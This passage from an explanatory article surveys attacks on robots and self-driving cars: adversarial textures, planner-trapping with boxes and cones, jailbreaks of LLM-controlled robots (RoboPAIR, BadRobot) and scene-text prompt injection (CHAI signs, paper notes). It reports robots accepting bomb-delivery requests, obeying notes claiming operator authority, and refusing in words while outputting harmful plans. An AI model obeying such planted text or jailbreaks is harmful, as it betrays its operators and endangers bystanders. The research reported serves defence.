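Here d is the error that the patch adds at each step, and k is the factor by which the existing error is multiplied. Let d be 1 millimetre. If the robot corrects a tenth of its error at each step, k is 0.9 and the total error never exceeds 10 millimetres, which a wide gripper might tolerate. With no correction, k is 1 and the arm is 50 millimetres off after 50 steps. If each error makes the next choice slightly worse, so that k is 1.05, the arm is about 210 millimetres off after the same number of steps.

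Attacks designed in simulation are less effective on real robots. Lu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the software that smooths a real arm's path, together with some slack in its mechanics, can partly compensate for bad decisions.

The timing of an error matters too, because an arm can recover from a poor approach more easily than from a dropped glass. Chen and colleagues' program for designing textures gave more weight to the moments when the scene was changing fastest. In one example, the grasp had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement 0.20. Against OpenVLA, a texture designed from a single image caused 69% of tasks to fail, while one designed this way over the whole movement caused 88.1% to fail.

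### Can a defence catch the pattern?

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add attacked images to the training data along with the correct response, so that the model learns to ignore the attack patterns. Chen and colleagues think VLAs are fragile partly because their training images are so clean, which supports this approach. But Lu and colleagues consider it impractical for large VLAs, since it would take huge amounts of data and computing power and could make the robot worse at its normal work. They did not test this, and a small program that only reads traffic signs should need far less data and computing power. Even with a small program, the attacker can design a new pattern against the retrained model.

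Cleaning up the image takes far fewer resources, but it did almost nothing against *Tex3D*. Chen and colleagues tried compressing the images, blurring them, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. The failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%, compared with 88.1% without a defence. This is not surprising, since the attackers had designed the texture to survive blur and changes in brightness.

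Looking from several viewpoints works better against flat patches than against textures that cover the whole object. In simulation, a patch that otherwise made every task fail caused failure in only 67.4% of trials when the camera angle varied and 63.4% when the object was turned. The *Tex3D* textures still made about 81% to 88% of tasks fail under such changes, because they cover the object from all sides. Moving the camera to get another view also slows the robot down. When views conflict, the robot faces the same problem as with conflicting sensors, because a rule that makes real signs harder to hide also makes it easier to add false ones.

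A depth check is useful against pictures of solid objects but probably not against patterns on real ones. It would have exposed the printed fire extinguisher, because a real one sticks out from the wall, which a depth camera or LiDAR could measure at close range. But an arsonist could replace the extinguisher with an empty shell of the right shape. Depth also doesn't help with a stop sign, which is flat with or without stickers, or with the *Tex3D* objects, which have the shape they should have.

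A broader test is whether what the camera detects is physically plausible. A car could compare the signs it detects with a map and stop at a junction where the map shows a stop sign that the camera has missed. It would still have to accept some signs that are not on the map, such as temporary ones at roadworks. For a robot arm, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes comparing the camera image with the position measured by the arm's joint sensors. When the researchers studied an older patch attack called UADA, they found that the model responded to the patch as if part of the robot were there. The joint sensors are independent of the camera, so they can show that the robot is somewhere else.

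This check is appealing because it needs no list of known patterns, but it may work only when the patch resembles a robot. Lu and colleagues noticed that UADA's patches look like a gripper, while their own do not imitate any object. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for a pattern that makes the model misjudge where the cup is without changing how it perceives the arm.

Defences for robots have received less attention than defences for image recognition in general. Of the 115 works on defence in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems. The reviewers also want defences to run in real time on limited hardware and to cope with new attacks. A slow but accurate check may be fine for a robot that inspects fire extinguishers at night, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres each second the check takes.

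## How can an attacker steer a planner whose sensors work correctly?

An attacker can lead a planner into a bad decision by arranging the robot's surroundings, even if the robot perceives them correctly. For example, someone can put a box on the pavement and rely on the robot to recognise it and respond normally by going round. The arsonist's printed fire extinguisher, by contrast, works only if the robot mistakes the paper for a real extinguisher.

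Checks for false signals or misleading patterns don't detect this attack. A second sensor would also detect the box, and a person looking at the camera image would see it. The attacker needs to know the robot's rules, such as when it takes another route, waits or gives way, and can often learn them by watching the robot work.

### Moved boxes

In Colledanchise's example, a household robot is bringing medicine home from a pharmacy. Each time it picks a new route, two criminals move cardboard boxes in front of it. Eventually the only way left is through an alley, where they can steal the robot undisturbed.

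He wrote that his runtime monitor, whose timer raises an alarm when the robot is late, could detect this attack. He gave no distances or times, but invented figures show how much depends on when the robot discovers the boxes.

Suppose the three routes home are 100, 120 and 150 metres long, and the robot travels at 1 metre per second. The criminals block the two shorter routes, leaving only the longest, which is the alley. The alarm is set for 180 seconds, so the robot can take the alley with 30 seconds to spare.

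| When the robot discovers the boxes | Enters the alley | Would get home | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both blocks at once | At 0 s | At 150 s | None |
| Loses 80 s finding them | At 80 s | At 230 s | At 180 s, 100 m into the alley |

The robot could lose 80 seconds by going 20 metres along each of the shorter routes, meeting the boxes and coming back. In that case, the robot has already covered two-thirds of the alley when the alarm sounds.

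In the first case the journey takes exactly as long as that route should. If the criminals seized the robot halfway along the alley, at 75 seconds, they would have 105 seconds to leave before the timer ran out at 180. If they only wanted to swap the medicine and could do it in under 30 seconds, the robot would get home on time and nobody would know.

A shorter limit does not help much. At 130 seconds, the alarm in the first case would sound when the robot was 20 metres from the end of the alley. It would also sound whenever roadworks or a street market closed both shorter routes.

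The monitor could instead forecast the arrival time by adding the time already used to the expected time for the remaining route. In the second case, the forecast at the mouth of the alley is 80 + 150 = 230 seconds, so the alarm sounds before the robot enters. In the first case, the forecast is 150 seconds and the alarm still does not sound. Forecasting therefore works against criminals who waste the robot's time, but not against those who let it see the boxes early.

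A timer measures only delay, so it can't detect the danger of the alley. An engineer could make the planner avoid alleys by adding a risk penalty, in seconds, to each route's travel time and having it choose the lowest total. With a penalty of 100 seconds, the alley's total is 250, far more than the other two routes. But those routes are closed, so the planner will choose the alley however large the penalty is, unless it can also choose not to go. If waiting outside the pharmacy has a total of 200 seconds, the robot will wait.

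The criminals have then stopped the delivery but have not captured the robot, which is standing on a street with other people around. That is usually the better outcome, though perhaps not for a patient who needs the medicine within the hour.

### A search for harmless objects that stop a car

Driving software usually plans in three layers. The first chooses the roads, the second decides on manoeuvres such as stopping or changing lane, and the third draws the exact path. Moving the boxes exploits the first layer. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where ordinary objects that block nothing cause the second layer, which they call behavioural planning, to stop the car or give up a manoeuvre it needs.

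One example comes from Apollo, the open-source driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. To decide whether a lane was open, version 5.0 took the width of the lane and subtracted a safety margin of 0.4 metres for an object on each side. The narrowest urban lanes are about 2.7 metres wide. With a box just outside the line on either side, the calculation is:

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The software used an assumed car width of 2.11 metres, so it treated the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road the car would stop and stay there.

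Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. It is a fuzzer, a tool that tests software with large numbers of varied inputs. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, but a car can stop for no good reason without its software crashing, so the researchers first had to define a wrong decision. They did so with rules called planning invariants. Under one rule, a car following its lane should keep going if every object is motionless and outside the lane.

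PlanFuzz then adds objects to a recorded driving situation. If a random change puts a box inside the lane, the program moves it to the nearest permitted place. The objects therefore always meet the rule's conditions, so any stop that follows breaks the rule.

PlanFuzz also needs to measure how close an arrangement of objects comes to stopping the car. With only one box at the edge of the lane, the free width in the example is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 metres, and the lane counts as open with 19 centimetres to spare. An observer outside the car would see only that it kept driving, but PlanFuzz uses the 19-centimetre margin. It adds up such margins over the conditions in the code that lead to a stop, keeps the arrangements with the smallest totals, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation.

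Wan and colleagues ran it on Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, another open-source system, starting from 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation, including junctions, lane changes and parking. It found nine previously unreported flaws.

| Situation | System | What the attacker adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following behind | No lane change, so the car may never arrive |
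| Passing a blocked lane | Apollo | A vehicle or object in front of the one causing the block | Permanent stop |
| Passing a blocked lane | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing still | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
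| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

The stop-sign flaw lies in how Apollo gives way to vehicles and bicycles that reached the junction first. It counted anything within five metres of a lane as waiting its turn, a distance greater than the width of a motorway lane. A bicycle chained up on the pavement therefore kept the car stopped indefinitely.

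PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. Without the distance measure it took 208 seconds, and without the step that moves objects to permitted places it took 165. An ordinary fuzzer found none of the nine flaws in 24-hour runs. The comparison favours PlanFuzz somewhat, because all four versions started from situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. But that advantage is unlikely to explain why the ordinary fuzzer found nothing, so PlanFuzz's design probably does matter.

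The researchers also report no false positives, meaning that every result broke one of their rules, but some of the rules are debatable. A motionless cardboard box outside the lane clearly gives no reason to stop. A person standing beside a crossing might be about to step out, and many careful human drivers would wait for at least a few seconds, but Apollo's behaviour is flawed because it could wait indefinitely.

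### From simulation to the road

PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position and size of every object, so recognition errors cannot cause the flaws it finds. Wan and colleagues tested three of these flaws in a simulator with the whole driving system running, more than ten times each. In one test, Autoware stopped about ten metres before two boxes beside an empty road. It was still there half an hour later, and the code contained nothing that would make it move.

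They also tested this flaw on a real car, a Lincoln fitted with LiDAR. They marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park and put a cardboard box and a bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the car while Autoware's detection and planning software processed the recorded data. In every frame, the software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop. This is good evidence that the decision does not depend on the simulator. The test does not show what the car would have done after its first stop, because the software was not in control.

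None of this shows that commercial robotaxis have the same flaws. The researchers needed source code, which companies such as Waymo do not publish. Their nearest evidence is a passenger's video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, but there was no official explanation. The car called a remote operator twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come.

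The code is also old now, as Wan and colleagues confirmed the Apollo 5.0 flaws in version 6.0, then the latest. They focused on rule-based planners because learned planners were still experimental. A robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA) has no line of code that sets a margin of 0.4 metres. It may still have learned an excessive margin from cautious demonstrations, but an engineer could not find it by reading the program. Wan and colleagues suggest that PlanFuzz could instead follow a learned planner's gradients, which measure how its output changes when its inputs change slightly, but they did not test this.

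### Why a smaller margin is not a simple fix

One of the nine flaws is probably a programming mistake that a patch could correct. The other eight come from caution, and Wan and colleagues think they are much harder to remove, because the manufacturer may have chosen the safety margin for good reasons. Reducing it everywhere would get the car past the boxes but would also bring it closer to parked cars whose doors might open.

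One proposal is a margin that depends on speed, since a slow car needs less room. If Apollo's margin fell from 0.4 to 0.2 metres on each side at walking pace, the free width in the narrow lane would be 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 metres. The car would fit with about 10 centimetres to spare on each side beyond the margin, so it would slow down and pass the boxes.

An attacker could then delay the car but not trap it, which is a large improvement. Setting the margin is still difficult, because the margin must also allow for the size of the vehicle and the state of the road. Sudden braking on a motorway exit can be dangerous, and Wan and colleagues mention rear-end collisions as a possible result. They also point out that an attacker can choose where the car stops. An attacker could stop a robotaxi outside a fire station, whereas accidental stops usually happen on ordinary streets.

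### Cones on bonnets

San Francisco residents stopped robotaxis in protest by putting a traffic cone on each car's bonnet (Fortune, 2024). A group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged this in a July 2023 video, before a vote on letting robotaxi companies expand in the city.

Placing a cone on a self-driving car's bonnet falls somewhere between false sensing and manipulated decisions. The car correctly detects a real object, but the cone may also block a camera's view of part of the road. Either way, driving off with a cone in front of its sensors would be more dangerous than stopping.

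Cruise, then one of the two robotaxi companies in the city, objected in Fortune (2023) that obstructing its cars interfered with food deliveries and free rides for night workers, and risked congestion for local people. The same article reports that the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had counted 66 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022. That number has no clear connection with the protest, because it covers the fire department's own encounters with the vehicles and most of the period came before the video.

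The protesters argued that the cars already got stuck without help. According to an NPR report republished by NorCal Public Media, dozens of robotaxis clogged a residential cul-de-sac, in a scene similar to a later prank in which 50 people ordered Waymos on a dead-end street. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organiser said. Cruise and Waymo replied that their cars were far safer than human drivers. Both claims can be true, because a car that stops in any uncertain situation may hit very few people and still block a lot of streets.

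Others have used the same caution against passengers. Futurism reports that Waymo's cars stop when they detect a person very close by, and that one night a protester punched the windows of one and threatened the three people inside for six minutes. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes how two men in San Francisco kept a woman's car from moving by blocking it, and asked for her phone number while she told them to move.

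The two men knew that the woman's car would not hit anyone. A human taxi driver would also have stopped for them, but he could have shouted at them, reversed, or at least been a witness they had to consider.

### The Denver egg thrower

Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026, and by late November it had linked one man to at least 30 attacks on its cars there. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stopped in front of a Waymo, took orange cones from the boot of his car and placed them around the vehicle "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He then threw eggs at it.

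People in Phoenix had used similar tactics in 2021, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Jalopnik also guesses at a motive, because the Corolla belonged to a fleet that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company that competes with robotaxis. Nobody had publicly identified the man, so the motive is unconfirmed.

The cones weigh very little, and the car could probably have pushed through them. A human driver would have got out and moved them. A robotaxi cannot do that, and it has good reason not to drive over cones, which normally mean roadworks or an accident. Even a car that had recorded who put them there would have trouble telling an attacker from a genuine road crew, which also stops in front of the traffic, gets cones out of a vehicle and sets them down by hand. An attacker can therefore control the planner's behaviour with cones that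 anybody can buy.

Waymo reported seven of the incidents to the police and asked for criminal charges. The response changed over the following weeks:

- Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert found that no criminal charges were appropriate and called it a civil matter, according to Jalopnik, which cites the local news site Denverite.
- Matt Jablow, who speaks for the same office, explained to The Denver Post that it did not consider the attacks a crime, since the cars were undamaged.
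- Jablow later confirmed that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a way to stop the man, as Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reported on 27 November.
- On 3 December, officials were still considering whether his actions were a crime, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

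The prosecutors first saw no crime, then looked for evidence that might show one. Waymo says it had to withdraw the cars for cleaning, at a total cost of about $2,000. That is less than $70 for each of the 30 attacks, which helps explain why the office saw little damage. The figure excludes lost fares and the time of anyone inside. At least one car had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who said he was more shocked than scared and thought the man had not noticed him.

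The cones matter more to robot designers than the eggs, although the public argument was mostly about the eggs. The man could have trapped the same cars without throwing anything, and he would have left even less damage.

In San Francisco, by contrast, prosecutors charged a man in August 2025 with four counts of vandalism, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. They alleged that he had jumped onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors, and that on other occasions he had broken mirrors, a sensor and a windscreen. Three of the counts involved damage above $400. The two cases suggest that prosecutors find it easier to act when an attacker breaks something than when he exploits a car's correct behaviour, though two cases in different states are weak evidence.

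### The cost of always giving way

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to study who gives way at a crossing. He argued that automated cars would be averse to risk, so pedestrians could step out in front of them with impunity, putting the cars at a disadvantage in busy streets. He also saw a possible benefit, since this might encourage neighbourhoods built around walking.

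A simple version shows why the car is in a weak position. Let q be the chance that an approaching car fails to give way. The pedestrian gains v by going first and loses h if the car hits him. Stepping out is worthwhile when:

(1 − q) × v > q × h

If the car always gives way, q is zero and a pedestrian always gains by stepping out. If avoiding an injury is worth 10,000 times as much to the pedestrian as saving a few seconds, a q of about 1 in 10,000 is enough to keep him on the kerb. Human drivers sometimes look at their phones, so their q is above zero. Pedestrians know this, and it accounts for some of the order on city streets.

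In theory, a manufacturer could restore that order by making its cars fail to give way once in every 5,000 times. The threat would deter people who know about it and think before they step out, but it would not protect a child chasing a ball or somebody who is drunk or not looking. If 100,000 such people stepped out in front of the cars, 20 would be hit, though none of them had tried to exploit the cars. No company could or should defend that policy.

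A car should therefore still give way, at least where the alternative is driving at people, but it can be made harder to exploit. One approach is to conceal that it is automated. Wan and colleagues cite complaints by Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers "bullied" their cars, for example by never letting them pull away from a stop sign. They also cite a 2016 report in The Guardian that the first self-driving cars would be unmarked for this reason. If a car is unmarked, other people can't be sure that it is automated. This works less well for a robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat and visible sensors on the roof.

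A car can also make itself harder to trap. It could keep enough space ahead to turn out, reverse when the road behind is clear, or drive away when someone approaches with a cone. None of these requires touching a person, but they do not help in a queue of traffic, and reversing near pedestrians could endanger them.

The remaining option is to punish exploitation afterwards. Robotaxis record what happens around them, and in Denver Waymo gave the police pictures of the man and his car. Such evidence would deter most people if a penalty reliably followed, but so far he has repeated the trick about 30 times.

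### Robots that try to get away

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) addresses a milder form of the same problem. Children in a Japanese shopping mall kept obstructing a robot, and some of them insulted, kicked or punched it. The researchers combined a statistical model of when this happened with a simulation of how people walk, so that the robot could predict abuse and move away before it began. In trials in the mall, children abused the robot less when it used the model.

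Leaving early is sensible, because once several children have surrounded a robot it has nowhere safe to go. But the method predicts the behaviour of children at play, and a criminal, unlike them, could study the robot's escape rule. If he knows that the robot moves away from groups, he can send a few friends to stand where he does not want it to go. The robot would then walk into the alley to avoid them, just as it would to avoid the cardboard boxes.

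To resist this, a robot has to consider whether somebody is arranging its surroundings on purpose. Wan and colleagues propose a detector for cars that would look for suspicious patterns in the placing of roadside objects, but they leave it to future work. For uncertain surroundings, Colledanchise recommends planning with a partially observable Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to facts that the robot cannot observe and chooses the action with the best expected result. In principle, those facts could include hostile intent, such as whether the person who put the boxes there is a thief. He warns that exact solutions take far too much computation, so a practical version would have to simplify a great deal.

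The harder problem is that real attacks are rare. If thieves block both short routes once in 100,000 deliveries, while roadworks, markets and accidents block both ten times, a robot that finds both routes closed should put the chance of an attack at 1 in 11, or about 9%. A robot that raises an alarm whenever both are closed will catch the attack, but ten of its 11 alarms will be false.

Whether that matters depends on what the robot does next. If it waits where it is and asks a human operator to look through its camera, stopping one theft is worth 11 calls in 100,000 deliveries. An attacker could still cause extra calls on purpose, and Colledanchise notes that false alarms and hoax calls can keep rescuers from where they are needed.

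The same error rate is unacceptable if the response is forceful. In another of Colledanchise's imagined cases, a police drone searching an abandoned building sees a woman fire what looks like a rifle at a man, and fires a Taser at her. The gun is a toy, and she is playing a game. He adds that human police officers have made similar mistakes and killed people. A robotaxi that drives on when it judges the person in front of it to be hostile could make the same mistake with someone directing traffic around an accident.

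## How can words redirect a robot that takes instructions in language?

An attacker may be able to change the task of a robot that takes instructions in language, whereas moving boxes in front of it would change only its route. One method is a jailbreak, in which a user phrases a harmful request so that it gets past the model's training. Another is prompt injection, in which someone who isn't a user puts text where the robot will read it, such as on a sign, so that the model treats it as an instruction.

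If someone tells the hospital robot to ram a visitor, it should refuse even if the speaker is a nurse, because the act is harmful. If a stranger's notice sends the robot to another ward, the errand is harmless, and the problem is only that the stranger has no authority to order it. Neither attack needs the access to training data that a backdoor usually requires.

### Asking a robot to do harm

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, presented RoboPAIR, a program that looks for jailbreaks automatically. They tested it on three systems, with a different level of access to each:

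- Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, with full access to its internal workings.
- The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics with GPT-4o as its planner, with partial access.
- The Go2, a robot dog from Unitree that used GPT-3.5, with no access except by speaking to it.

The harmful tasks included delivering a bomb, spying on people and colliding with them. The robots refused when the researchers asked directly, but with RoboPAIR the success rate was often 100%. Robey and colleagues describe the Go2 result as the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use.

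RoboPAIR could revise a request over up to ten rounds, so a 100% success rate does not mean that every version worked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are also old models now, and these rates may not apply to their successors. But other models have been vulnerable too. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) report in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* that a team led by Jones adapted chatbot jailbreaks in 2025 to take complete control of robots run by vision-language-action models (VLAs).

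In *BadRobot*, the other early demonstration, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked VoxPoser, Code as Policies and ProgPrompt, three research systems that turn language into robot plans or code. Gong and colleagues note that the manipulation worked through speech.

*BadRobot* identifies three weaknesses. First, an attacker can manipulate the robot's language model, as with a chatbot. Second, the model may have gaps in its knowledge of the world, so it plans something dangerous even though nothing in the request suggests danger. Third, the model's words may not match the robot's actions. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that a model may refuse a command in words and still output a harmful plan that the robot can execute.

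This mismatch between reply and plan does not arise in a chatbot, where a refusal in words is the whole response. If the hospital robot said "I can't do that", the nurse would reasonably assume it would not move. A program that checked only the reply would miss the movement too, so a safeguard has to check the plan as well.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* also argues that automated jailbreaks require a lot of computing power and significant access to the target model. The computing power needed may discourage a casual attacker, but the access requirement is less reassuring, since Robey and colleagues jailbroke the Go2 when they could only speak to it.

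### Why refusals fail when a request changes form

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, usually from examples. An attacker can present a harmful action differently, for instance as part of a story, so that the request no longer resembles those examples. If the robot complied, its movements would cause the same physical harm as if the attacker had asked for them directly.

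*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on protecting robots from hijacked instructions, describes an attack called Blindfold that uses apparently harmless language to hide an unsafe physical effect. A model that looks for malicious wording would not detect this attack.

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need safeguards that take account of context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand, even though the instruction and much of the movement can be the same. A useful kitchen robot has to pour hot water, so it cannot refuse every such request the way a chatbot can refuse every request for a bomb recipe.

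Penn Engineering attributes the jailbreaks discussed in the paper to earlier research, so they should not count as new trials confirming the 2024 results. Fazl Barez, a co-author of the paper, later described tests on "a range of AI-controlled robots" in an article for Oxford Martin School. In one test, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez does not give the number of attempts or a success rate. Choosing a location is only a plan, and he does not report that the dog went there.

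The paper proposes explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. Written rules and better training could help a model recognise more harmful requests, but they would still depend on the model's judgement, which a jailbreak manipulates. Barez therefore wants some protections that work even when the model is wrong.

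### Why agreement is not the same as action

A jailbreak causes physical harm only if three conditions hold. The model must accept the request. Its plan must be valid, meaning it uses commands the robot has and suits the actual surroundings. The robot must also be able to carry out the plan, with enough reach and strength and without triggering a safety stop.

Chatbot jailbreaks often fail the second condition. Robey and colleagues found that an earlier program designed for chatbots often produced calls to functions that did not exist in the robot's software. It could also produce a plan that a wall or other obstacle made impossible. RoboPAIR therefore checks whether the robot has the functions that the code uses.

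Suppose the model accepts 90% of an attacker's requests, 60% of the accepted requests lead to a valid plan, and the robot can carry out half of the valid plans. The share of requests that end in action is:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

Out of 100 requests, the model accepts 90 and produces valid plans for 54, and the robot completes 27. A study that counted only acceptance would report a 90% success rate, although 73 requests led to no physical action.

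This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 79% of the time. Real attempts are less independent. For example, a robot without an arm can never pick up a knife, even if its model accepts every instruction to do so.

The two later rates are also poor protection because they reflect the robot's limits in planning and carrying out tasks, which manufacturers are trying to reduce. If both rates rose to 0.9, 73% of requests would end in action, even though the model would be no easier to jailbreak.

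Studies stop at different points in this chain. Robey and colleagues tested Dolphins by asking it for dangerous driving plans based on seven short recorded street scenes, so no car could hit anyone. For the bomb delivery, the robot only had to walk forward one metre and sit down, which almost any working robot dog can do. A program that monitored speed and balance would not detect the danger, which would come entirely from what somebody had put on the robot's back.

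### Signs that redirect drones and cars

In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied the other route, in which the attacker controls only text in the robot's surroundings. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls their work the first academic exploration of such attacks on robots.

The researchers designed signs for three tasks. A drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide how to drive, and another drone had to find a particular police car. GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model with public parameters, made the decisions. The signs could change decisions such as which roof the first drone chose or whether the car stopped for pedestrians.

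The team then printed signs for a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The attack succeeded if the model told the first vehicle to proceed. The first three rows below come from images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
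| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real vehicle, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small real vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. InternVL often gave that answer even when no sign was present, so the sign caused only some of its errors. Its results on the driving task varied by about 15 percentage points either way, so the sign's true effect there could be small.

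The figures for the real vehicle come from photographs taken with its camera under different lighting and from different positions. The researchers recorded the command the model gave for each photograph. The results show that a printed sign can still influence the model's commands despite shadows and camera distortion, but they do not measure how often the vehicle would have crashed.

Tests in a flight simulator give better evidence that the wrong answer leads to the wrong movement. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the researchers put a sign on a roof covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, although its angle and the light kept changing.

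The attacker in these tests had considerable advantages, since he knew the robot's task and the standing instructions given to its model, and could try out signs on the same model beforehand. He did not need to know how the model worked inside. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand the text redirecting the robot.

### The robot reads the sign correctly

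In one test with the real vehicle, GPT-4o's written explanation included the vehicle ahead, an accurate quotation of the sign and the possibility that moving forward could cause a collision. GPT-4o still took the sign to indicate that moving forward was safe.

The model had recognised the obstacle and read the sign. Its error was one of semantic authority, meaning that it gave the sign's text priority over a danger it had detected. Better perception would not have prevented this, so Liu and colleagues class scene-text attacks separately from attacks that corrupt perception.

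The police-car test is a less clear case. The attacker put the police department's name on a civilian car, and the model identified it as the car the drone was looking for. A police officer watching the video might have made the same mistake. The sign was a false claim about the car's identity and did not order the drone to do anything. To reject the claim, the drone would have to check it, for instance by comparing the number plate. The roof sign was also a claim, but the debris was visible in the same image.

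Such text can also reach a robot by means other than a sign. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested several sensory channels on a robot system with five language models, running each version of the attack 100 times.

### Paper notes beside a robot arm

Samarakoon and colleagues used ordinary printed notes, without first searching for the most effective colours. A camera above a table photographed plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and one note. A vision-language model then had to plan how a robot arm should put a piece of fruit in the blue basket.

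The team tested 20 misleading notes and one friendly note that had nothing to do with the task. They combined each with three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the operator's command and three models, and ran every combination ten times, for 5,670 trials. The models worked only from photographs, so the arm never moved.

In trials with misleading notes, GPT-4o gave the result the note called for 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. The friendly note never had this effect, so having paper on the table did not by itself cause the errors.

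These averages include notes that never worked and notes that worked most of the time. Simple labels for the baskets had no effect on any model. Notes that claimed to come from the operator, the system or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. The most effective single note averaged 80% across the three models. An attacker would not choose a note at random, so the overall averages understate what he could achieve once he had found an effective one.

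A more detailed command made the problem worse. Gemini's rate was 41.2% when the operator stated the whole sorting rule and 21.3% when the command only named the basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating the rule gives the attacker something to rewrite. Notes that changed the sorting rule never worked under the simpler commands.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The researchers conclude that the models noticed the text and gave it priority over the operator. Their test searched the explanations for particular words, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Still, the result shows that the notes could work even when the models noticed them.

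In Samarakoon and colleagues' trials, Qwen seems to have been both less likely to mention the notes and better at rejecting them. It obeyed a note in 90 trials, and mentioned and rejected one in about 345. When its explanation mentioned the note, Qwen therefore obeyed it about 21% of the time, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. The paper's explanation for Qwen's better result is less convincing. It says that Qwen mostly ignored the notes and always obeyed the ones it mentioned, but these figures contradict the second claim.

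### Why robots cannot ignore signs and gestures

Robots would miss warnings if they used the simplest defence, which is to disregard all text in their surroundings. A car would miss a handwritten notice that a bridge had collapsed, and a hospital robot would roll past a sign that the lift was out of order. Such a sign may be the only information about what has changed since the operator gave the instruction, possibly hours earlier.

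In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with three signs that all tell a car to turn right. One leads it round a roadblock, another points to a car park it does not need, and a malicious one would send it off a cliff. The words are identical, so the correct response depends on where the sign is and what lies to the right.

They tested seven models with useful and misleading text. Their dataset included household tasks, where a useful sign might say that the microwave was out of use, and image-editing tasks, where it might say that a picture was under copyright. They counted a sign as effective if it moved the model's plan closer to what the sign was meant to achieve than to what the user wanted.

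In the comparison of defences, GPT-5 never followed the misleading text, but it followed the useful text only 3.7% of the time. A test that used only attacks would have made it look perfectly secure. GPT-4o followed 65% of the useful text and 8% of the misleading text. These rates may differ for robots in the street, where ignoring a sign can be fatal and text is harder to read than a caption on an image.

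Police officers and road crews create a harder problem because a self-driving car has to follow a stranger's instruction to break a rule that it normally must obey. An officer may wave the car through a red light, and a flagger may direct it onto the wrong side of the road. Burbano and colleagues point to several videos in which self-driving cars struggle to understand flaggers' signs.

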